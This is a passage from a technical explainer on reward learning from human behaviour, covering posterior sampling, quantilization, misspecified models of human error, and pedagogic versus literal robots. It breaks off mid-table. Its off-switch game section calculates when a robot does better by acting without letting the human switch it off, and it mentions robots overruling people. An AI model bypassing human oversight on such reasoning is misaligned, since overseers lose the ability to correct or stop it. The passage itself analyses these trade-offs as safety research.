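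In the delivery game, with each delivery as its own episode, R keeps sampling until it happens to send staples. The rules then compare as follows:

| Rule | Expected total over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Full planning | 850.5 |
| Posterior sampling | 801.3 |
| Highest expected reward, one step ahead | 500 |
| Most probable θ | 495 |

Sampling was the worst rule for a single delivery, but here it recovers most of the value of full planning without calculating what information is worth. If R acts on the most probable θ, it always sends paperclips and learns nothing. Osband and colleagues likewise warn that optimising for a point estimate overstates what an agent knows and can make it stop exploring too early.

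Regret is the reward lost by not following the best policy for the true MDP. With S states, A actions and episodes of length τ, the expected regret of posterior sampling after T steps grows no faster than τS√(AT), apart from logarithmic factors. This bound about doubles when the number of steps quadruples, so the average regret per step tends towards zero. In simulations, posterior sampling beat UCRL2, an algorithm that explores by assuming that poorly understood actions are as good as the data plausibly allow.

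The 2013 bound averages over the agent's prior, but later work gives worst-case guarantees. *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (2017) proves a near-optimal bound for a related algorithm without fixed episodes. *A Provably Efficient Model-Free Posterior Sampling Method for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Dann, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that needs no explicit model of the environment and, under suitable conditions, matches the best known bounds for optimisation-based methods.

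Osband and colleagues note that posterior sampling is neither the best possible policy given the prior nor a direct approximation of it. Their agent sees its rewards, whereas R learns about θ only through H. If H reacted to none of the deliveries, sampling would earn 45.45 per round indefinitely, and R would do better to keep making the mixed batch.

### Choosing at random among good actions

Randomness may also protect against errors in the reward R has learned. Argmax tends to pick actions whose value R overestimates, even if R's errors are unbiased. For example, if the true values of 100 actions are drawn from a standard normal distribution, and R's estimate of each has an independent error drawn from the same distribution, the highest estimate will average about 3.5, but the true value of that action will average only about 1.8.

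The loss can be far larger if the learned reward is badly wrong about a few unusual actions. Jessica Taylor's remedy, quantilization, picks at random from the better actions instead of taking the top one. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, explains that the method starts from a base distribution over actions. This might give each action the probability that a person would take it. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top 10% of the base distribution, and draws one action from that part.

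In general, a q-quantilizer keeps the top fraction q. At q = 1 it simply imitates the base distribution D, and as q approaches zero it picks the best action that D allows. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D. If every action a has a hidden cost c(a) that is never negative, then

expected cost of quantilizing ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore causes at most ten times as much harm, on average, as drawing an action from D, even though nobody knows which actions are harmful.

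As an example of the trade-off, suppose people are equally likely to choose any of 1,000 actions. The learned reward is correct for 999 of them, whose values are evenly spread from 0 to 1. It gives the last action a value of 2, but its true value is −10.

| Rule | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| Argmax | −10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | −0.10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.84 |
| Imitation, q = 1 | 0.49 |

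*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten, so a random pick is very likely safe.

The earlier proof that R never needs to randomise doesn't rule this out, because it assumes the probabilities are known. Quantilization is meant to give a guarantee that holds whichever actions have hidden costs. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that in a continuous range of actions, each action has probability zero under D. Its hidden cost could be unlimited without raising the average cost of D. A rule that always picks one action therefore has no such guarantee, even if it balances reward against similarity to human behaviour.

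Carey also shows that the guarantee is narrow. It applies when the learned reward can underestimate an action by no more than a known amount. If only overestimation is limited, either plain optimisation or plain imitation has a better guarantee. If neither error is limited, only imitation has a guarantee.

In three experiments with deliberately poor rewards, quantilizers did better than agents that maximised those rewards. They clearly beat imitation only with a simulated hopping robot, and only at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, a car on a hill and a pinball game. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. Carey's abstract overstates these results in saying that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks".

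Someone still has to supply a trustworthy base distribution and choose q. *Embedded Agency* asks where such a distribution would come from, and *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open how an agent could adjust its own threshold. MIRI also says that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, partly because the factor of 1/q can compound. A robot that quantilizes separately at each of five steps with q = 0.1 can make a harmful sequence up to 100,000 times as likely as it was under D. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to multi-step decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

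*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that optimising less strongly reduces performance too much to be a worthwhile safety measure, because it restricts all of an agent's planning. It is more favourable towards training agents with a short planning horizon, citing evidence that this can prevent language-model agents from exploiting their reward over several steps. For R, a short horizon would also remove the incentive to run experiments such as the staples delivery.

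### When the belief is right, and when it is wrong

If R's belief is correct and its planning is complete, it needs neither posterior sampling nor quantilization. In the example with 1,000 actions, the harmful action's expected value falls below 1 if R gives it more than a 1/12 chance of being worth −10 instead of 2. Argmax then picks the best of the harmless actions. The bias in the example with 100 actions also disappears if R knows the two standard deviations, because it then halves every estimate and expects 1.8 from its choice.

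A wrong belief can stop R from looking for the evidence that would correct it. Suppose the deliveries continue forever with γ = 0.95, and R is 99% sure that H wants paperclips. A full planner would test this belief by sending staples only if its confidence were below 1/(2 − γ), or about 95%. At 99%, it sends paperclips forever, and if H actually wants staples, it never earns any reward. Under posterior sampling, R sends staples with probability 1% in each round and discovers its mistake after 100 rounds on average. Osband and colleagues' long-run guarantee also holds for any environment to which the prior assigns a probability above zero.

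Sampling can't help if H's true θ is missing from Θ. If H also wants R to leave some steel for other products, but no θ in R's model includes a preference about steel, then nothing she does can teach R to save it. Hadfield-Menell shows that a robot with an incomplete model of a person's preferences can go on taking suboptimal actions indefinitely. When everything the person values draws on shared resources, optimising a fixed objective that omits some of what she values can reduce her utility by an arbitrarily large amount, because the robot takes resources from whatever the objective leaves out.

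Quantilization could limit this damage if the base distribution reflects what R's model omits. If people use up the last of the steel once in 1,000 times, a 0.1-quantilizer will do so at most once in 100. Hadfield-Menell proposes restricting changes to anything the objective doesn't mention and letting the person revise the objective at regular intervals. Revision can guarantee an improvement at each stage if the objective covers the things that currently matter most to her relative to the resources they use, the robot avoids wasting resources, and it changes the world slowly enough for her to respond.

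## What happens when the person does not choose the best action

An argmax model of H gives every action except the best one a probability of zero. R multiplies its belief by these probabilities, so a single mistake by H can reduce R's probability for the true θ to zero. Later evidence cannot raise it again, because each update only multiplies that zero by another number.

### One slip in the office game

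Suppose θ is 0.51 in the office-supplies game, so a paperclip is worth 0.51 to H and a staple 0.49. H chooses by softmax on the reward from her own turn, with β = 1. She makes two staples (worth 0.98) with probability 32.7%, one of each (worth 1) with probability 33.3%, and two paperclips (worth 1.02) with probability 34.0%. She will therefore often make the mistake of choosing two staples, which gives her 0.04 less reward than two paperclips.

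An argmax robot that sees H make two staples concludes that θ is below 0.5, which rules out the true value. If H then makes two paperclips, which an expert would do only for θ above 0.5, no value of θ fits both actions. The denominator in Bayes' rule is then zero, and R has no belief to act on. The same failure would occur if H instead made one of each, since an expert does that only when θ is exactly 0.5. Under this model, no value of θ is consistent with two different actions, and this H's first two actions differ about 67% of the time.

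A softmax robot that knows her β also favours staples at first. Its mean for θ falls from 0.5 to about 0.355, and if it had to act then, it would make 90 staples. After the two paperclips, the mean returns to 0.5 and the robot makes 50 of each, which is the best output for θ = 0.51.

With softmax, R can recover from H's mistake even when β is high. Suppose that in the earlier kitchen example, H wants a sandwich but prepares tomatoes by mistake, then faces the same choice several more times and picks bread each time. With the same Q-values and even starting odds, R's belief that H wants a sandwich changes as follows.

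| H's actions so far | Softmax, β = 1 | Softmax, β = 5 | Argmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 5.7% | below 0.001% | 0% |
| Tomatoes, then bread once | 16.9% | 0.005% | undefined |
| Tomatoes, then bread twice | 40.3% | 0.7% | undefined |
| Tomatoes, then bread three times | 69.2% | 50.7% | undefined |
| Tomatoes, then bread four times | 88.2% | 99.4% | undefined |

An H who wants a sandwich loses 3 units of reward by choosing the tomatoes, and an H who wants soup would lose 1 for each choice of bread. For large β, it therefore takes three choices of bread to offset one mistaken choice of tomatoes. Raising β further doesn't change that number, but under argmax no number of bread choices is enough.

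A designer can also avoid zero probabilities with an ε-greedy model, in which H takes the best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random. Every mistake is then equally likely, however much reward she loses by it.

### Which modelling errors are harmless

A softmax model can be wrong too, since nobody's mistakes follow the formula exactly. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors in a model of H still let R learn a usable reward function. They assume that R has unlimited observations, which rules out sampling error, and that it finds a reward function under which its model reproduces H's behaviour exactly.

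The learned reward function counts as successful if it has the same best policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, if it ranks all policies in the same order. The table shows what each model tolerates.

| Model of H | Same best policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Argmax | No errors | Not guaranteed even if the model is correct |
| Softmax | Any H who takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only a wrong β |
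| Maximal causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on entropy |

The argmax result doesn't depend on the zero-likelihood failure, because the analysis covers only behaviour to which the model gives a nonzero probability. An argmax robot assumes that the actions it observes are the best ones. If H's actions differ from her best ones, R learns a reward function under which they would be the best. A softmax robot will learn H's best action as long as she chooses it more often than any other. For example, she might choose it 40% of the time, and R will still learn it even if no value of β fits how often she chooses each of the others.

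These guarantees apply to the decision problem in which R observed H, and R may face a different one. In the office game, suppose H has θ = 0.51 and β = 1, but R assumes that β is 0.1. After watching her for a long time, R concludes that θ is 0.6, because an H with θ = 0.6 and β = 0.1 would behave exactly as she does. Both values of θ rank H's three options in the same order, so R has met the stricter standard. But R chooses among larger quantities, and if θ were 0.6, its best choice would be to make 90 paperclips. These are worth 45.9 to the real H, who would have preferred 50 paperclips and 50 staples.

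Skalse and Abate show that none of the three models can guarantee a reward function that still works after the environment's dynamics or the discount factor γ change. The models are also not robust to a wrong assumption about the dynamics or discount factor that H uses. Skalse and Abate find this second result surprising, since designers often pick γ somewhat arbitrarily.

### How far a small error can spread

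The analysis by Skalse and Abate is all or nothing, so a model with γ = 0.951 fails if the true value is 0.95. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask instead how large the error in θ can be when the model is slightly wrong. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where π* is H's real policy and π̃ is R's model of it:

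D = Σ π*(a) · log(π*(a) / π̃(a))

If H ever takes an action that the model gives probability zero, D is infinite. An argmax model of a person who sometimes slips therefore has infinite error by this measure, however rare the slips are.

The first theorem shows that when actions are continuous, R can infer θ badly even if its model of H is almost exactly right. For any model and any set of observations, there is a possible H whose policy is as close to the model as we like, but for whom the squared error in R's estimate of θ is more than half of the largest squared distance between any two values of θ.

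In their example, H picks a number between 0 and 1. If her θ is below 0.001, she is a billion times as likely as the softmax model predicts to pick a number in one tiny interval. If the interval is a trillionth wide, the probability that she picks a number there is still only about 0.1%, and D is roughly 0.02. But if R's only observation falls in that interval, it is strong evidence that θ is very low, and R's model does not account for this evidence at all.

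This requires a person whose quirks fall exactly on the actions R happens to see. The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of θ. Roughly, as the reward for chocolate rises, someone who has come to prefer it to vanilla can't switch back. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) · D

D is now an average over the states H visits, and c measures the curvature of the log-probabilities. Halving the model's error halves the bound. Hong and colleagues note that the assumption can fail even in a simple navigation task.

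For a wrong discount factor, they also bound D itself by

2 · |A| · R_max · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

With five actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed γ̃ of 0.95 and a true γ* of 0.9, the bound is 100, which is too large to be informative. But it does show that the error goes to zero as γ̃ approaches γ*, a case that Skalse and Abate had left open.

The experiments support the more optimistic theorem. In three grid worlds, a simulated H could stop at a nearby square worth 1 or take a riskier route to a goal worth more. H either underestimated the 30% chance of moving in the wrong direction or gave too little weight to later rewards. In both cases, the error in θ grew less than proportionally with the model's error.

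Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The experimenters trained a policy to imitate the players and used it as the true H. They then moved R's model step by step from near-optimal play towards this policy, and the error in θ fell as the model improved. The test used one policy fitted to all ten players, so it doesn't show how well R would learn from any one of them.

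### Mistakes that repeat

Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many observations, but a consistent bias does not. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a person who plans only four steps ahead in a grid with one reward nearby and another further away. She doesn't take the far reward into account, so she goes to the near one. A robot that assumes softmax choice infers that the far reward can't be much better.

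For example, suppose the near reward is worth 1, and R thinks the far one is equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 2. With β = 10 and no discounting, softmax gives her a 99.3% chance of going to the near reward if the far one is worth 0.5, and a less than 0.005% chance if it is worth 2. After one trip, R is almost certain that the far reward is worth only 0.5. But she would have made the same trip in either case, so R's belief should have stayed at 50%. Each further trip makes R more confident, even though it provides no evidence about the far reward's value.

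Chan and colleagues compared a robot that knew the person's type of irrationality with one that always assumed softmax with β = 10. They tested both on randomly generated decision problems and a simulated car. Assuming the wrong model did much more harm than the irrationality did when the robot knew about it. Hong and colleagues report that the same work also found that a known irrationality can let the robot learn more than it would from perfect behaviour.

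In the follow-up experiment by Malik and colleagues, some simulated humans had another consistent bias, a preference for waiting. They received an extra reward of 0.25 each time they waited, compared with 1 for the right meal. In the two-recipe game described earlier, waiting signals a sandwich, so a person who likes to wait can send that signal by accident.

R could try to learn the bias and the reward function together, but many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. For a single choice, someone with Q-values Q and coefficient β acts exactly like someone with Q-values −Q and coefficient −β. The second person wants the opposite of the first and reliably picks what she likes least. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner which prefers the simplest joint explanation will always have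 such degenerate solutions available. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the two in separate steps but ran into serious practical difficulties.

R can also be wrong about which actions were available. If the kitchen has run out of tomatoes and R doesn't know it, R will treat H's choice of bread as evidence that H doesn't want soup. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that such errors can be catastrophic.

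### Mismatched partners in the kitchen

Malik and colleagues tested what happens when a robot trained with one model of H works with an H who behaves differently. They used the kitchen game with three ingredients and four recipes. The simulated H either taught, as in the CIRL solution, or acted as though she were cooking alone, as in the IRL solution. In each case she was either rational or chose actions by softmax. They trained one robot for each of these four types of H and paired every robot with every type. The table gives the proportion of games in which each pair made the right meal.

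| H's actual behaviour | Robot trained on CIRL, rational H | CIRL, softmax H | IRL, rational H | IRL, softmax H | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, rational | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Teaches, softmax | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Doesn't teach, rational | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Doesn't teach, softmax | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.66 | |

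H's behaviour had the largest effect on how often the human-robot pairs succeeded. They succeeded more than 90% of the time when she taught, even if she made mistakes. When she didn't teach, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and about 40% if she wasn't. Malik and colleagues conclude that teaching makes the pair more robust to her errors.

The other experiments changed H and R together, but this one lets us separate their effects. When H was rational and taught, a robot that didn't expect teaching did just as well as one that did, as long as both were trained to assume a rational H. When H was rational but didn't teach, the corresponding two robots scored 0.70 and 0.74. Almost all of the benefit in these games therefore came from H's teaching, and little or none from R expecting it.

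Switching only the training model from argmax to softmax left the average for CIRL robots at about 0.77 but lowered the average for IRL robots from 0.76 to 0.66. The softmax IRL robot was the best partner for the H it was trained on, an erratic cook who doesn't teach, but the worst partner for the other three. Allowing for mistakes isn't always safer, because a robot that expects noise may discount a clear signal.

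Small differences in the table mean little. A robot trained on the rational H who doesn't teach should be her best possible partner, yet the CIRL robot trained on a rational H did 4.5 percentage points better with her. The gap must come from chance or an imperfect solution. The averages also treat the four types of person as equally common.

The CIRL robot trained with an argmax model of H did well with a softmax H who taught, even though the argmax model assigns zero likelihood to actions that aren't the best. This is possibly because R follows a stored plan with a reply to every action, so it never has to compute an undefined belief. But the replies to unexpected actions may be poor, because improving them doesn't raise the plan's expected reward under the argmax assumption.

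### Is it safer to take people literally?

A pragmatic robot expects H to teach, and it may misread her if she doesn't. Milli and Dragan prove that this is the worse of the two possible mismatches. Let U(H, R) be the pair's shared reward. Then

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

The first inequality holds because a pragmatic robot is the best response to a pedagogic human. The second holds because a pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does. The third holds because a literal robot is the best response to a literal human. The proof works for any game with a shared reward, and H doesn't have to be rational, as long as teaching a literal robot works at least as well as not teaching it.

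The earlier grass and pavement example shows how this connects to the zero-likelihood failure. Suppose the grass is allowed, and a literal human happens to take the pavement one day and the grass the next. After the first day, a literal robot still thinks the grass may be allowed, so it can correct itself on the second. A pragmatic robot is already certain that the grass is forbidden, so on the second day it sees an action to which it had assigned zero probability.

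Milli and Dragan then tested the robots on the routes of the sixty people in the coloured-tile experiment. Each robot had to guess the true reward function from eight options. As expected from the proof, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with people who were teaching, though not significantly so.

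One explanation is that some people in the teaching group did not teach. The pedagogic model fitted better than the literal model for only 70% of the group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. But the pragmatic robot still did better than the literal one in this simulation, so the mixture explains only part of the result. Milli and Dragan attribute the rest to unknown differences between people and the model.

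A model in which each action has a 50% chance of being pedagogic predicted people's routes far better than the pragmatic robot's original model, but using it didn't make the robot's guesses about their goals more accurate. Milli and Dragan point out that predicting actions and inferring goals are different tasks. A model can predict actions better by matching the overall frequency of each action, without making it any easier to infer which goal an action serves.

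The proof that a better predictor can be worse at inferring the goal uses an invented set of nine observations. Both models in the example have a prior that treats two goals as equally likely, although one goal produced six of the nine observations. With the correct prior, the better predictor is also better at inference. A better predictor can still be worse at inference in other cases, but in this example it is worse only because the prior is wrong.

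Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that even if the model of H is inaccurate, a pragmatic robot responds more strongly to her cues, which gives her more control over the outcome. Their block game allows a comparison. As before, R gives a 20% probability to the shape that needs both new blocks at the side. If H doesn't teach and wants the other shape, with one block at the side and one on top, she is equally likely to start with either. Working through the cases gives these rewards:

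| Pair | H wants both at the side | H wants one on top | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic H, pragmatic R | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Pedagogic H, literal R | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal H, literal R | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal H, pragmatic R | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The averages are in the same order as Milli and Dragan's. The pragmatic robot earns more on average only if more than half of people teach. If R gave the rarer shape a probability of just 1%, about 98% of people would have to teach.

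However, the first column supports the reply. An H who wants both blocks at the side can never get her shape with a literal robot, but she always can with a pragmatic one, as can anyone else who knows the signals. If we care most about whether a person can correct her robot, this may matter more than the average reward. But Lazarski and Fernández Fisac exclude clearly suboptimal moves, such as placing a block far from the structure, and they don't test the robot with real people. Someone who accidentally puts her first block in the wrong place can make a pragmatic robot certain of the wrong shape.

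### When a robot should leave the decision to a person

A robot that allows for human mistakes also has a reason to overrule people. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose R assigns a 90% chance to its action being worth 1 to H and a 10% chance to its being worth −1. H knows which it is, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If R waits, a rational H stops the action only when it is harmful, so the expected value is 0.9. Waiting for a rational H is never worse than acting at once or switching off, because she always picks the better of the two.

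Now suppose H chooses by softmax with β = 1. She lets a good action go ahead 73% of the time and a bad one 27% of the time, so waiting is worth

0.9 · 0.731 − 0.1 · 0.269 = 0.63

R does better by acting without asking. In general, if R believes with probability q that its action is good, and H makes the right decision with probability p, acting is worth 2q − 1 and waiting is worth p + q − 1. R should therefore wait only if H is right at least as often as R expects to be, that is, if p ≥ q. With q = 0.9, this requires β to be at least log(9), or about 2.2.

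An argmax robot expects 0.9 from waiting, so it leaves the decision to H even when she is noisy. If its confidence in the action is justified, this lowers its expected reward from 0.8 to 0.63, but H can still switch it off. A softmax robot acts without waiting for her, which is right only if its confidence is justified. If the action is in fact good only half the time, acting at once is worth 0 and waiting is worth 0.23, so the argmax assumption protects H when R is overconfident.

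Softmax also implies that H makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the action is worth 10 or −10 instead of 1 or −1, an H with β = 1 almost always decides correctly, so waiting is worth about 9, compared with 8 for acting. A robot with this model would bypass her only on minor matters. But real people can make serious mistakes about important decisions, and a robot that knew this might overrule them on those decisions too.

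*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error. It shows that the robot's best choice depends on five statistics, and argues that the softmax assumption is typically unrealistic.

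## What the most probable action cannot express

A person who always takes her best action never misleads a robot by mistake, but she doesn't show how strongly she prefers that action. In the earlier kitchen example, an H who wants a sandwich has Q-values of 3 for bread, 2 for meat and 0 for tomatoes. Under argmax, she prepares bread every time, and she would do the same if meat were worth 2.99 or −50, so R learns only that bread ranks first.

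Under softmax with β = 1, R eventually sees bread 70.5% of the time, meat 26.0% and tomatoes 3.5%. The odds between any two actions depend on the gap between their values:

log(P(a) / P(a′)) = β · (Q(a) − Q(a′))

Here log(70.5/26.0) is about 1 and log(26.0/3.5) is about 2, so R recovers both gaps. If R doesn't know β, it can't recover their sizes, but it still learns that the second gap is twice the first.

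### Which reward functions remain possible

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions R could not tell apart even after watching H forever. If H chooses by softmax and R knows β, R can miss only two kinds of change to the reward. One adds a bonus for entering a state and subtracts an equal amount, after discounting, for leaving it. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. Neither changes how policies rank in that environment, so R learns the full ranking.

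If H chooses by argmax, R can't rule out any reward function that has the same best actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that this is enough to rank all policies only in an environment with one state and two actions. With three actions, the values 3, 2, 0 and 3, 0, 2 produce the same behaviour because the first action is best in both. If the first set were correct but the robot had learned the second, it would choose the worse of the two remaining actions whenever the first was unavailable.

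R can learn that two actions are equally good for H only if she sometimes takes each of them. If she breaks ties by a fixed rule and chooses bread, R can't tell whether meat would have been just as good. It may then learn a reward function under which the two tie, and prepare meat even if H prefers bread.

Chan and colleagues give an example in which one action is worth θ, a whole number of at least 1, and the other is worth 0. A rational H takes the first action whatever θ is, so R learns nothing about θ from argmax behaviour. A softmax H takes it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ)), which differs for every θ, so R can identify θ exactly with unlimited observations. In practice, R may need a great many. At β = 1, H takes the worse action about once in 8,100 choices if θ is 9 and once in 22,000 if θ is 10.

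R needs to know θ if it faces a choice that H never faced. Suppose R can either do nothing, for a reward of 0, or take a gamble that yields θ with probability 2/7 and −1 otherwise. The gamble's expected reward is (2θ − 5)/7, so R should refuse it if θ is 2 and accept it if θ is 3. H's argmax behaviour is the same for both values, so R cannot use it to distinguish them.

This is consistent with the earlier result that even a softmax model can't guarantee a usable reward function once the environment changes, because the two results make different assumptions about what R knows in advance. In the full version of this example, Chan and colleagues assume that reaching a certain state is worth θ whichever action leads there. Skalse and colleagues allow every possible reward function, including ones that value the same state differently depending on which action led to it. If an action never led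 to that state while R was watching, H's behaviour provides no evidence about the reward for reaching it that way. The designer of a CIRL game can exclude such reward functions by choosing Θ, but this is safe only if H's true reward function is not among them.

### When noise helps and when it doesn't

People can also teach a robot by comparing two outcomes. Skalse and colleagues find that comparisons with softmax noise reveal more than comparisons without errors. If H always picks cake over a biscuit and a biscuit over nothing, R can't tell whether she would rather have a biscuit for certain or a 50% chance of cake. Suppose instead that she picks cake over a biscuit 73% of the time and a biscuit over nothing 95% of the time. At β = 1, cake is then worth about 1 more than a biscuit, and a biscuit is worth about 3 more than nothing. If nothing is worth 0, the gamble is worth about 2, so R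 can infer that she would rather have the certain biscuit.

The extra information comes from the form of the noise. Under softmax, H makes fewer mistakes when the gap is larger, so the gap can be estimated from her error rate. In the ε-greedy model, her error rate is the same however strong her preference is. Skalse and colleagues warn that their result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. If H picks cake in 73 of 100 comparisons, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the gap still runs from about 0.55 to 1.44.

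A rational H can also reveal how strong her preferences are if R offers her different choices. Suppose she prefers a guaranteed biscuit to a 70% chance of cake, but prefers an 80% chance of cake to the biscuit. The biscuit is then worth between 70% and 80% as much to her as the cake. Skalse and colleagues prove that a complete set of error-free choices between gambles determines the reward function, except for its scale and changes that don't affect the ranking. Under argmax, her choices therefore fail to show the strength of her preferences only when her options are too few or too similar.

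Consistent biases can be informative too. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging between two slower cars, with four reward functions that differed in how much she cared about her speed. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged in much the same way under all four. When she planned only three or five steps ahead and cared enough about speed, she left the road to overtake. R gained almost no information about her reward from the far-sighted driver, but about half of what it needed from the one who planned three steps ahead. Both drivers followed the best plan they could find, without random noise. R learned more from the short-sighted one because her behaviour varied more with her reward.

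The same work tested eight kinds of irrationality, including softmax choice, on 20 randomly generated decision problems. At their most favourable settings, R learned more from seven of the eight than from perfect behaviour. These results assume that R knows exactly how H is irrational. With the wrong model, R could do worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its prior.

### A robot that expects some mistakes

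R's expectations of H also limit what she can communicate, even if she makes no mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a follow-up to their 2016 grid experiment, in which H chooses an instructive path and R learns by maximum-entropy IRL. That method's parameter λ, like β, sets how close to optimal R expects H to be. They varied λ and found that the reward R lost by acting on its estimate of θ was smallest at an intermediate value of λ.

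The example with actions worth θ and 0 shows why both extremes fail. The table gives how often R expects H to take the better action.

| θ | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 73.1% | 99.995% |
| 2 | 50% | 88.1% | above 99.999% |
| 3 | 50% | 95.3% | above 99.999% |

R infers θ by comparing H's behaviour with what it would expect for each θ. Every θ predicts the same behaviour at λ = 0 and almost the same behaviour at λ = 10, where H should nearly always take the better action. At λ = 1, the predictions differ enough for H to show R which θ is correct. If θ is 1, she can do this by taking the better action about three times in four over many choices.

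H deliberately gives up some reward to do this. The experiment changed only R's expectations, so it shows that a softmax model of H can be useful for reasons other than accuracy. It doesn't provide a value of λ for other tasks, since the best value depends on the reward's units and the available paths.

### A ceiling on the literal robot's belief

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a case in which H can't communicate her goal to a literal robot, however rational the robot thinks she is. Their example uses the earlier block-building game, in which H and then R add one block each, scoring 1 for a correct block and −1 for an incorrect one. Goal A is the shape that needs both blocks at the side, and goal B is the shape that needs one at the side and one on top.

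A literal robot assumes that H ignores its reactions. If she wants A, she must place her block at the side. If she wants B, either position is correct, so she picks each half the time. Let b be R's prior belief in A. After H places her block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

belief in A = b · 1 / (b · 1 + (1 − b) · ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

Seeing H put her block at the side can at most double the odds that she wants A. A prior of 0.1 can rise to at most 0.18, a prior of 0.2 to 0.33, and a prior of 0.5 to 0.67. These limits assume that H is perfectly rational. With any finite β, an H who wants A would sometimes put her block on top by mistake, so seeing it at the side would be weaker evidence for A.

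If R's new belief in A is p, placing its own block at the side is worth 2p and placing it on top is worth 2(1 − p), so R chooses the side only if p > ½. Since p = 2b / (1 + b), this requires 4b > 1 + b, or b > 1/3.

If b is below 1/3, as in the earlier example with b = 0.2, both of H's actions lead to shape B, so an H who wants A can't get it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot incorrigible in the short term, because nothing H does can correct it in time.

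More generally, suppose k actions are best for the goal H wants, and all of them are also among the m best actions for the other goal. The ceiling is then mb / (mb + k(1 − b)), which is above one half only if b > k / (k + m). In the block game, k is 1 and m is 2, so the threshold is 1/3. If the other goal allowed ten equally good moves instead of two, the threshold would fall to 1/11, because H would be less likely to choose that particular move under that goal.

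The ceiling applies to a single action. If H and R built several copies of the same shape, each side placement would double the odds in favour of A. Starting from b = 0.2, R would reply wrongly on the first copy, be undecided on the second and favour A on the third.

### Imagined mistakes can create a signal

A pedagogic H chooses her action by predicting how the literal robot will respond. Let x be the probability that this robot places its block at the side after she does, and y the probability that it places its block on top after she does. Her two options then have these values:

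| H's action | If she wants A | If she wants B |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 2x | 2(1 − x) |
| Top | −2y | 2(1 − y) |

At b = 0.2, x and y are both 0 for a literal robot that chooses by argmax. This produces the tie described earlier. Both of H's actions are worth 0 if she wants A and 2 if she wants B, so her choice carries no information about which she wants.

The tie arises because argmax discards information about R's belief. A side block raises R's belief in A, but not above one half, so R's best reply doesn't change and H gains nothing from the shift in belief.

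A softmax robot responds to this change. After H places her block at the side, the robot assigns a value of 2/3 to the side and 4/3 to the top. With β = 1, it chooses the side with probability x = 1 / (1 + exp(2/3)), or 0.339. After H places her block on top, the robot is certain of B, and its options differ in value by 2. It then mistakenly places another block on top with probability y = 1 / (1 + exp(2)), or 0.119.

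If H wants A, the side is therefore better than the top by 2(x + y), or 0.92. If she wants B, the side is worse by 2(x − y), or 0.44. A rational H now always chooses the side for A and the top for B. A pragmatic robot that expects this can identify her goal from one block, and its argmax reply is then always correct.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac build this robot from a chain of models:

| Player | Plans around | Chooses by |
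|---|---|---|
| Literal H | nobody | a random draw from her best actions |
| Literal R | literal H | softmax |
| Pedagogic H | literal R | the best action |
| Pragmatic R | pedagogic H | argmax |

Only the pragmatic robot acts in the real game, and it simulates the other three. The softmax robot's mistakes therefore never happen there, and their only effect is to give the simulated H a reason to choose one action over the other.

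The size of the signal depends on how noisy the simulated robot is. The table shows how much H gains by choosing the action that signals her goal, again at b = 0.2.

| Literal robot's β | Gain from the side if she wants A | Gain from the top if she wants B |
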